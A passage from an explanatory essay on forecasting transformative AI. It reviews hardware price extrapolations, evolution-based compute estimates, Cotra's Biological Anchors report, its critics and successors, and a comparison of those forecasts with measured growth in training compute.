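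He also argued that nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to developing one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. But if the result can be copied, the cost of training is spread over all the copies, so a far more expensive computer may be worth using. By 2020, training a leading system could cost $100 million, according to a paper by Khan and Mann that Carlsmith quotes.

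Carlsmith's report appeared just as cheap hardware reached Moravec's figure. Carlsmith noted that existing computers already matched the estimates he found most plausible, but cautioned that this doesn't mean human-level AI is near. The Biological Anchors report of the same year used his estimates to help work out how much training human-level AI would need.

### How the error grows with lead time

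Moravec's price trend held for more than twenty years, but a single success could be luck. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the same kind of extrapolation on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer. Their rule works with the logarithm of the cost, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

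$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, or drift, and $n_t$ is a random shock whose typical size is $K$. This model is called a random walk with drift. Shocks accumulate because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, whereas in an ordinary straight-line fit the cost returns to the line after an unusual year.

To forecast $T$ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last $m$ yearly changes and assumes that the cost will keep changing at that rate. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The shocks of the next $T$ years add up to a variance of $K^2T$. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of $K^2/m$, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which multiplies its variance by $T^2$. Together they give

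$$\text{error variance} = K^2\left(T + \frac{T^2}{m}\right)$$

With 20 past changes and a lead time of five years, the bracket is 5 + 25/20 = 6.25. Its square root is 2.5, so the typical error is 2.5 times the size of a typical yearly shock. At 20 years the bracket is 20 + 400/20 = 40, and the typical error is 6.3 times the size of a yearly shock. The accumulated shocks contribute more to the error than the mistake in the drift does until the lead time reaches 20 years. After that, the mistake in the drift contributes more, and the error grows almost in proportion to the lead time.

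Using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of $\mu$ and $K$, the formula gives these errors for forecasts 20 years ahead from 20 past changes:

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical error in cost | Typical error in arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | factor of 4.6 | 3 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | factor of 11 | 5 years |
| Solar panels | 10% | factor of 2.6 | 9 years |

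If transistor costs fall about 22,000-fold in 20 years, an error of a factor of 4.6 in the predicted cost moves the date when they reach a given level by only about three years. Solar panels have a smaller error in cost but a larger one in time, because their costs fall more slowly.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. From every possible past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which gave over 6,000 forecasts. The errors grew with lead time as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. They attribute this to good and bad years each tending to come in runs. Correcting for this raises the 20-year error for transistors from about three years to about four. At the longest lead times, progress was on average slightly slower than forecast.

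These results come from technologies that did improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. The hindcasts therefore measure how predictable a technology's progress is if it keeps improving, not the chance that it will stop.

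Wright's law ties costs to production instead of time, with costs falling by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), its forecasts and those based on time usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence.

### When the trend itself changes

The formula is valid only if the drift stays the same. The test data contained changes of trend, but Farmer and Lafond found them too small and rare to ruin the forecasts on average. For computers, though, the rate has changed several times. According to Moravec, capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

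His forecast was sensible partly because he didn't rely on the fastest of these rates. AI programs in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, so 100 million MIPS was 17.6 doublings away. Computers would have reached it in about 2016 if their power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Kurzweil expected the acceleration to continue, but in 2020 about $1,000 bought a hundredth of the speed he had forecast for that year, even counting 16-bit operations.

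Bostrom was more cautious, writing in 1998 that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond about 15 years. To predict further ahead, he wrote, forecasters would have to consider directly what was physically feasible.

Progress has since slowed. In *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos found that computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. Individual AI chips have improved at a similar pace. Carlsmith prices Nvidia's V100, a 2017 chip that does about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, at about $10,000. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, does about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's chief executive quoted that year, $10^{14}$ FLOP/s on a B200 costs between $1,300 and $1,800. The B200 is four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic,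 which is often precise enough for running a model but rarely for training one.

Uncertainty about how much computing the brain does matters more when hardware improves more slowly. Carlsmith's range covers four orders of magnitude, or about 13 doublings. Hardware would have crossed that range in 13 years at the pace of the late 1990s, but takes 28 years with a doubling time of 2.1 years.

The price of a chip also no longer determines how much computing AI researchers can use. Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 39 per cent a year, while the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year. Most of the difference comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. Moravec's early forecasts gave dates that were too early because he assumed that someone would pay for a very large machine, a possibility his later forecasts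 left out.

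## The cost of repeating evolution on a computer

Forecasts based on the brain's speed left out the compute needed for training. Evolution is the only process we know of that has produced human-level intelligence from scratch, so some forecasters set their threshold for AGI at the amount of compute evolution used. Evolution did this through blind mutation and natural selection, with no planning. If a search of the same size on a computer would do as well, this threshold is an upper limit on the compute AGI needs. A forecaster can use it without knowing how intelligence works.

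### The premises

Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy objects could fly long before engineers built aeroplanes, and in 1976 Moravec argued that intelligent animals should likewise give AI researchers confidence that machines can be intelligent. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it before long. Nearly all the disagreement is about the second premise.

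Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke the argument into smaller claims. Their version for a computer search is roughly this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. It did so without extraordinary luck.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to run a search as powerful as natural selection's.
4. Such a search will therefore produce human-level AI before long.

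A looser version of the argument leaves out the claim about fast computers. It assumes instead that if blind evolution solved a problem without great luck, the problem can't be extremely hard for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this presupposes optimism about engineers. Both versions depend on the claim about luck, but only the version that includes fast computers gives a number to compare with a trend.

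### Counting operations since the first neurons

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), known as the Biological Anchors report, gives the usual estimate. It counts only the computation done by nervous systems, multiplying the time they have existed by the total number of operations they perform per second.

Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. For the rate, Cotra uses nematodes, the group of tiny worms that includes *C. elegans*. That species has about 7,500 synapses, so she allows each worm $10^4$ FLOP/s. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive range from $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$, and she takes the middle:

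$$10^{21}\ \text{worms} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{16}\ \text{s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

On her figures, a human brain does 100 billion times as much computing as a worm's. Seven billion people together manage about $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP/s, not far below the worms' $10^{25}$. But the population has been this large only recently. Even if seven billion people had been alive for the past 200 years, their brains would have done about $4 \times 10^{34}$ operations, less than a millionth of the total. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, and their brains did a thousandth as much computing as the worms. The long dispute about how fast the human brain computes therefore hardly affects this threshold, which depends on how many tiny animals there were and how much each one computed.

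Insects could account for as much of the computing as nematodes. Shulman and Bostrom assume $10^{19}$ insects, each with 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly. At the nematode's rate of about 33 operations per neuron per second, these insects would do three times as much computing as the nematodes. The neuron count is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.

Shulman and Bostrom then raise the total to $10^{25}$ neurons to cover other animals. They calculate that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would take a computer running at $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOP/s, though their own inputs give about $10^{34}$ for the lower figure. At $10^{34}$ FLOP/s, the computer would perform $3 \times 10^{41}$ operations over the year, close to Cotra's total. At the upper figure, it would perform $3 \times 10^{51}$. The two totals differ only in how much detail the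 simulation of each neuron includes.

GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, so $10^{41}$ FLOP is almost 16 orders of magnitude more. If training compute kept growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, it would reach that level in about 25 years. If spending stopped rising and only computing power per dollar kept improving at its recent pace, it would take about 110 years.

### The world around the neurons

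The estimate includes the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world they evolved in. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objected that a computer can't work out how neurons would fire without also simulating what the animal senses. To train the Go program AlphaGo, a computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the program. Simulating a Go board takes almost no computation, but simulating a planet might take a great deal. Sempere compared the video game Minecraft, which needs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP/s, with a £1.2 billion supercomputer for simulating the atmosphere, which does $6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s. He didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and didn't settle how large the error was.

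*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, collects this objection and others by Ege Erdil, Jennifer Lin, Marius Hobbhahn and a blogger called Meanderingmoose. Ahuja and Schmidt posted the review as an unpolished draft after a two-month project in 2023.

| Change to the estimate | Proposed by | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cotra | $10^{41}$ |
| Add a simple simulated world | Sempere | $10^{41}$ |
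| Use the Earth's energy supply instead of counting neurons | Erdil | $10^{45}$ |
| Simulate living things and their surroundings atom by atom | Meanderingmoose | $10^{60}$ |
| Allow for luck in evolution | Erdil | $10^{41}$ to $10^{47}$ |
| Allow for the variety of brain designs evolution tried | Lin | higher, no figure |
| Allow for methods better than evolution | Hobbhahn | lower, no figure |

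The simple world doesn't change the total because Ahuja and Schmidt counted only one computer running for a billion years. But one copy of Minecraft couldn't hold $10^{21}$ worms. Giving every worm its own machine of that speed would raise the total to $5 \times 10^{48}$. Sharing machines would take much less compute. The amount needed for the neurons would also run one such machine for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. Nobody knows whether that would be enough. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve and made little progress.

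Meanderingmoose counts one operation per second for every atom in ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. Real molecular simulations need far more than one operation per atom. But Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best environment for evolving intelligence. They expect an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning to work better and need less computation.

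Erdil's figure of $10^{45}$ FLOP measures something different from the standard estimate of evolution's compute, though it is sometimes presented as that estimate. He starts with the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules a year, and divides it by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. This gives $10^{47}$ erasures a year. He then reduces the figure by about 11 orders of magnitude, because one operation takes many erasures, real processes waste energy, and most sunlight plays no part in evolution. The result is $10^{36}$ FLOP a year, or $10^{45}$ FLOP over a billion years.

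Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on this by assuming that the Earth turns energy into computation as efficiently as a human body. They reported an upper limit of $2 \times 10^{40}$, but the method they describe gives a much larger number. A body uses about 100 watts to support a brain that does $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and at that efficiency a billion years of sunlight yields $4 \times 10^{46}$ operations. Their smaller result must depend on further deductions, so it is a poor reason to revise Cotra's figure.

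### Searching better than evolution

Natural selection is a wasteful way to look for intelligence. Population sizes depend on how much food there is, not on how many animals are needed for the search, and an animal's survival often depends on chance. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of selection acts on unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites, and that organisms keep producing mutations that have always been fatal. An engineer could avoid all of this, and could set tests of intelligence that get harder in small steps. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate how much computation this would save. It might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and 25 would reduce $10^{41}$ operations to $10^{16}$, fewer than a desktop graphics card does in an hour.

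Existing AI systems are evidence that AI can be developed with far less compute than evolution used. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, equal to a hundredth of a second of evolution at Cotra's rate. GPT-4 took about two seconds' worth. If AI needed as much compute as evolution did for the same ability, neither system could do more than the earliest animals with neurons. However, GPT-4 learned from text written by people, whom evolution had already produced. The comparison shows that training on human knowledge takes little compute, but it is weaker evidence that a search starting from nothing would too.

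Lin, by contrast, suspects that evolution tried a far wider range of brain designs than AI researchers have, with more complicated wiring, so a search of today's network designs might miss whatever makes brains work. Cotra gives about a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI built with 2020 methods would need more compute than her evolution estimate. She considers 25 per cent defensible but doesn't see how anyone could justify 50 per cent.

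### How much luck evolution needed

All these estimates assume that one run of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom ask how we could know that. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. Because of this *observation selection effect*, we could only ever have observed a success, so we may be unable to infer the odds from having observed one.

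Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, each alone in a numbered room. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who exists. Someone who wakes up in a room then learns nothing about the coin until they see the room number. If it is one of the first ten rooms, the ten-person outcome becomes a hundred times as likely as the thousand-person outcome. The *self-indication assumption* is the further claim that a person's existence is evidence that more people exist. With this assumption added, a person should favour the thousand-person outcome by a hundred to one before seeing the room number, and a number from one to ten brings the odds back to even.

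On the self-indication assumption, intelligence is almost certainly not very hard to evolve, because there would be vastly more observers like us if it evolved easily. In the example of one planet in $10^{1000}$, no realistic amount of biological evidence could outweigh this argument. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion drawn from almost no data. On the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't help us judge how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

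The convergent intelligence of crows and octopuses is evidence of this kind, because the selection effect guarantees success only in our own line of ancestors. It suggests that the path from a simple wormlike ancestor to a clever animal isn't extremely improbable, but it doesn't show how lucky that ancestor was to have neurons, or how hard the rest of the path to human intelligence is. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a crow's brain might be a dead end, much as a chess program can't grow into a general intelligence. The absence of a second species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, since the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

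### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983, based on when we arrived, that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet has. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics and the pace of evolution on biology, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than the Sun ages, we should expect to find ourselves on a young planet. If it usually took far longer, most planets would run out of time, and the few successes would tend to come late, as ours did.

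He attributed the delay to *hard steps*, essential events that each take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. If there are $n$ such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period $t_0$, the share that have succeeded by time $t$ is therefore

$$\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{n}$$

and the average time left over is $t_0/(n+1)$. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, which gives:

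| Number of hard steps | Average time left over | Successful planets as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 52% |
| 7 | 0.7 billion years | 22% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 1% |
| 100 | 0.06 billion years | fewer than one in a billion |

Our arrival a billion years before the deadline is evidence against dozens of hard steps, but it doesn't show how hard the steps were. Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks. Some locks take minutes or less on average, while others take 10 or 100 hours. Among burglars who succeed, each hard lock will have taken about the same time, some 15 or 20 minutes, even if it would take a million years on average.

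In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie and colleagues combined the dates of major transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, with very broad initial assumptions about how long each should take. They found that the expected times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Broad assumptions favour that result because they give substantial probability to enormous waiting times, which the dates can't rule out because of the selection effect. The paper lists what could overturn the result, including a model that explains the long delays without rare accidents.

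Daniel Mills and colleagues proposed an alternative to Carter's hard-steps model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They begin with five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, about as even as Carter's model predicts. But Mills and colleagues argue that each step may have had to wait until the Earth's surface could support it, and might then have happened quickly. They add that an event that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out. They say researchers can test this alternative, but they don't claim to have disproved hard steps.

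A hard step in evolution affects the compute needed for AGI only if the computer has to repeat it. Engineers don't need to reinvent the cell, so the origin of life could have been extremely unlikely without adding anything to the estimate of $10^{41}$ FLOP. Luck after the first neurons appeared would raise the estimate. If the step from simple brains to human intelligence takes 600 billion years on average, evolution would complete it within 600 million years only about once in a thousand tries, and the expected compute would be $10^{44}$ FLOP.

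When there are several hard steps, lengthening one run raises the chance of success more than adding separate runs. With six steps, a run ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed. Hanson has suggested that there are about six hard steps and one space-colonising civilisation for every $10^{20}$ planets. Overcoming those odds would take a run about 2,000 times as long, rather than $10^{20}$ separate runs. Erdil's allowance for luck, which draws on Hanson's model, is at most six orders of magnitude. It falls to zero if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the past ten million years, because a hard step is unlikely to have occurred in so short a time. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

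### Evolution in software

Researchers have also run evolution on computers. The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra in 1990 with a single program, 80 instructions long, that copied itself inside a simulated computer. Copying errors supplied the mutations, and programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites only 45 instructions long soon appeared and reproduced by using their neighbours' copying code, and other programs evolved resistance to them. Ray hadn't designed the parasites or the resistance, but the programs never became steadily more complex. Many became shorter, because short programs copy themselves faster.

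Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processing time for solving logic problems. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski, who runs the long-term bacterial experiment, and three colleagues used Avida to reward nine logic functions, with the largest reward for the most complex one. The most complex function evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only that function, it evolved in none of 50. Evolution could build a complex function if useful intermediate stages led up to it. This supports the idea that well-chosen tests would save a great deal of compute, but the researchers knew which simpler functions to reward, and nobody has a comparable list for general intelligence.

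Bedau, Snyder and Packard compared an artificial ecosystem called Echo with the fossil record in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998). By their measure, useful new adaptations kept accumulating in the fossil record but not in Echo. Researchers call this missing property *open-endedness*, and it is still hard to produce. Simulations may simply use too little computation. A computer doing ten billion operations a second for a year completes about $3 \times 10^{17}$, more than 23 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's total. Alternatively, the simulated worlds may be too simple to keep rewarding new abilities. In that case, faster computers alone wouldn't help, and Sempere's objection about the environment becomes more serious.

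In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulated soup with random programs that could overwrite one another. Programs that copied themselves often emerged, although nobody had supplied a self-copying program or rewarded copying. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) replaces random mutation with a language model that suggests changes to a program, and keeps the versions that score best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. But AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the results, and its language model had already learned from human work, so we can't tell from its success how much computation a search without that help would need.

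## The Biological Anchors report of 2020 and how it has held up

In the Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when an AI project would be able to afford the compute to train a "transformative model", many copies of which would together amount to transformative AI. She considered six compute thresholds and gave the highest, evolution's $10^{41}$ FLOP, a weight of only 10 per cent. Her median estimate was about 2050, but in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the report, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

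The report first estimates how much compute a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020. It then estimates how much compute the best-funded project could buy in each later year, and how much less would be needed as methods improved.

### The six anchors

Cotra's main estimate starts with a model about as powerful as a brain. Carlsmith had concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s was probably enough to do the brain's tasks. Cotra compared engineered systems with natural ones, and existing AI programs with animals (she matched DeepMind's StarCraft player with a honeybee), and allowed a machine ten times as much. Her model therefore does $10^{16}$ FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, an amount that for a language model is three or four words.

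The compute needed to train it is

$$C = F \times D \times H$$

$F$ is the FLOP per subjective second, $D$ the number of examples the model learns from, and $H$ the *horizon length*, which is how much experience the model needs before it learns whether it did well. A gambler at a slot machine finds out within a second, but someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Larger networks need more examples. Extrapolating from small networks gives about $10^{14}$ for one this size, on the figures in Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, so

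$$C \approx 10^{16} \times 10^{14} \times H = 10^{30} \times H$$

Nobody knew the right horizon length, $H$. A short horizon is enough for a model to learn to write books if a good book is mostly a string of good sentences, but the horizon must be long if the model can learn the skill only from finished books. Cotra used three ranges of $H$, which gave three of her six anchors.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
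|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much compute as a brain does while growing up | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | $H$ from 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | $H$ from 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | $H$ from 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
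| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all nervous systems have done | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The other 10 per cent is for the possibility that all six are much too low. The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the weights come from Alexander's review. The review gives short horizons more weight than long ones, whereas Epoch AI's summary gives them 15 and 20 per cent respectively.

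A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for the billion seconds from birth to age 32 does only $10^{24}$ operations, a little more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra thought AI would require far more, because engineers usually fall short of nature's efficiency, and because if so little compute were enough, a project the size of AlphaStar would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI. She raised her median estimate to $10^{28}$ and still gave this anchor the lowest weight.

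The genome anchor is the oddest. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, less than a hundredth of the number of parameters in GPT-3. Cotra argued that evolution had searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than among brains themselves, and that researchers might be able to do the same. Alexander objected that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times as large as ours, and that much of the human genome has nothing to do with intelligence.

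### A probability for each year

For the second half of the calculation, Cotra extended three trends. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. A dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP in 2020, and she assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. She also assumed better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, with a different limit for each anchor.

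In 2040, for example, the largest project would spend about $180 billion, and a dollar would buy 256 times as much compute as in 2020, for a total of $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. Twenty years of improvements in methods would make each operation as useful as 100 to 1,000 operations in 2020, so the project would have the equivalent of roughly $10^{33}$ FLOP in 2020.

The probability that this is enough is a weighted sum over the anchors:

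$$P(\text{year}) = \sum_i w_i \, F_i(C_{\text{year}})$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of anchor $i$, and $F_i(C)$ is the chance that $C$ FLOP is enough if that anchor is right. In a rough version for 2040, $10^{33}$ FLOP is enough under the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, has an even chance of being enough under the genome anchor, and is too little under the others. The sum is 5 + 20 + 5, or 30 per cent. Cotra's own calculation used wider and smoother distributions.

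She estimated the probability at about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She expected the model to overestimate the chances in the near term, when something other than compute might hold AI back, and to underestimate them late in the century, when researchers would probably have found other routes.

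In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives several reasons, including a lower bar for what would count. A model that could automate AI research might be enough, since it could help develop other capabilities. She also thought it more likely that training with short horizons would work.

Other forecasters at the time were more cautious than Cotra. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced the trends in Cotra's model with forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The model then gave a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60 per cent by 2100. By 2023, some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong.

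### Yudkowsky's attack and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The essay is a dialogue in which one of the speakers is an imaginary Open Philanthropy. Alexander's 2022 review covers the exchange and the replies.

Yudkowsky began with the record of such forecasts, citing Moravec's 1988 prediction that a supercomputer would match the brain by 2010. The hardware was ready in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Cotra could answer that Moravec had ignored training, but Yudkowsky thought Moravec's more basic mistake was to assume, without grounds, that an AI would use computation as a brain does. Similarly, a brain runs on 20 watts, but that is no reason to predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a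 computer with 20 watts.

Yudkowsky's second argument was that a new method would make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implied that methods had become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then have been able to match the AI of 2021 if given 50 times the compute, which Yudkowsky considered absurd. One commenter, Mark Xu, replied that every method has a range in which more compute helps, and that new methods mostly extend that range. On that view, progress looks smooth as long as researchers keep finding methods that suit the computers they have.

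Yudkowsky also pointed to Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fit the rule exactly. Matthew Barnett tested it on a collection of past forecasts. A straight line fitted to all of them didn't match the rule closely, but when he excluded forecasts of dates after 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that the report doesn't assume AGI will come from 2020 methods. By the time a project can afford to train one enormous network by brute force, somebody will probably have done so or found a cheaper method. The calculation therefore gives a rough upper limit on when AGI will arrive, as he had argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also thought Moravec's forecast would look impressive if AI arrived a few decades after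 2010, since most people in 1988 saw no reason to expect it.

An upper limit holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a larger version of GPT-3 would plateau not far above GPT-3's level. That suspicion now looks wrong, because developers have built far more capable systems by scaling up neural networks, though they also changed how they train them. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds no new method of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. He considers the models that "think" at length before answering, which appeared in 2024, too small a change to count.

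Yudkowsky may still turn out to be right that the report's estimate was too late. He argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because current methods would pay off sooner or because people would find better ones in the meantime. In that case, Karnofsky's defence would not make the estimate correct. AGI in 2030 would be consistent with 2050 as an upper limit, but Cotra considered that reading and chose to present her results as a rough central estimate.

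### A few guessed inputs

Other critics accepted the framework but disputed its numbers. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate restatement of the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, a project can eventually afford any threshold, even a rerun of evolution. He also noted that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, and that she said she had spent less time on this forecast than on any other part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) similarly points out that she put most of her work into the threshold, where the estimates cover more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the trends.

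In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of the hardware study discussed above, objected that Cotra gave the threshold a wide distribution but used single values for trends such as the rate of algorithmic progress. He argued that this made her final probabilities overconfident. He also had two more years of data and expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. He concluded that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040.

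Alexander tested the model's sensitivity in 2022 and found that his changes made little difference. He changed the weights, cut the spending limit to a tenth, lowered economic growth from 3 to 2 per cent, and made hardware improve more slowly and algorithms improve faster. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. But he changed all of these at once, and the faster algorithms partly cancelled the slower hardware and the lower spending. Changing one trend at a time would have shown how much each mattered.

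### Davidson's successor model

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a new version of Cotra's model in 2023, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Cotra's model leaves out any useful research that AI systems do before the threshold. Davidson explains that counting this work brings the date forward, because these systems help to develop their successors.

His model starts with AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and estimates how long it will take to reach 100 per cent. His best guess was that this would need 10,000 times more effective compute. According to the abstract published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the model's median time for that increase is only three years. The increase is this fast in the model because revenue from the first useful systems pays for more chips, and the systems themselves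 speed up the design of chips and algorithms.

Alexander wrote in his 2026 review that the new model moved the median from 2053 to 2043, which is still later than most of the dates he now considers plausible. Feedback from AI research can't explain the rest of the difference, because it had barely begun in the years under review.

### The report card

In February 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare Davidson's inputs with what had happened since. Alexander extended the comparison to Cotra. The table compares her trends from 2025 onwards with the figures Crox and Alexander took from Epoch AI.

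| Yearly growth | Cotra, from 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4x | about 2.5x |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x to 5x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x to 1.4x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.4x to 2.6x | 10.7x to 12x |

Alexander's figures are at the low end of the measured range and Crox's at the high end. *Forecasting* gives a growth rate of 4.2x a year for training compute, which lies between them. Part of this growth came from longer training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had modelled.

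Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, which is hard to reconcile with their inputs. Crox puts Davidson's original rate at about 2.5x, and Cotra's trends multiply to nearly the same rate. Alexander also uses 3.6x for the measured growth in training compute alone. Cotra did expect faster growth before 2025, while spending rose to $1 billion, so her average depends on which years one includes.

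Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude of compute, which would place the threshold near the medium-horizon anchor.

| Growth in effective compute | Years for twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x, Cotra's trends from 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6x, the expected rate according to Alexander | 22 | 2042 |
| 5.6x, Cotra's trends with algorithmic progress at 3x | 16 | 2036 |
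| 10.7x, as measured | 12 | 2032 |

The slowest rate gives the result closest to Cotra's median, which is another reason to think that 3.6x overstates what she expected. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress removes 14 of the 18 years between the first and last rows.

Spending is harder to judge. Her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was close, though perhaps a little high, since one estimate puts the cost of training GPT-4.5, released that February, at about $400 million. She expected spending to double every two years after that, which looks far too slow if recent growth continues. The error has so far come mostly from algorithms, but a growing share will come from spending.

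### How the algorithmic estimate went wrong

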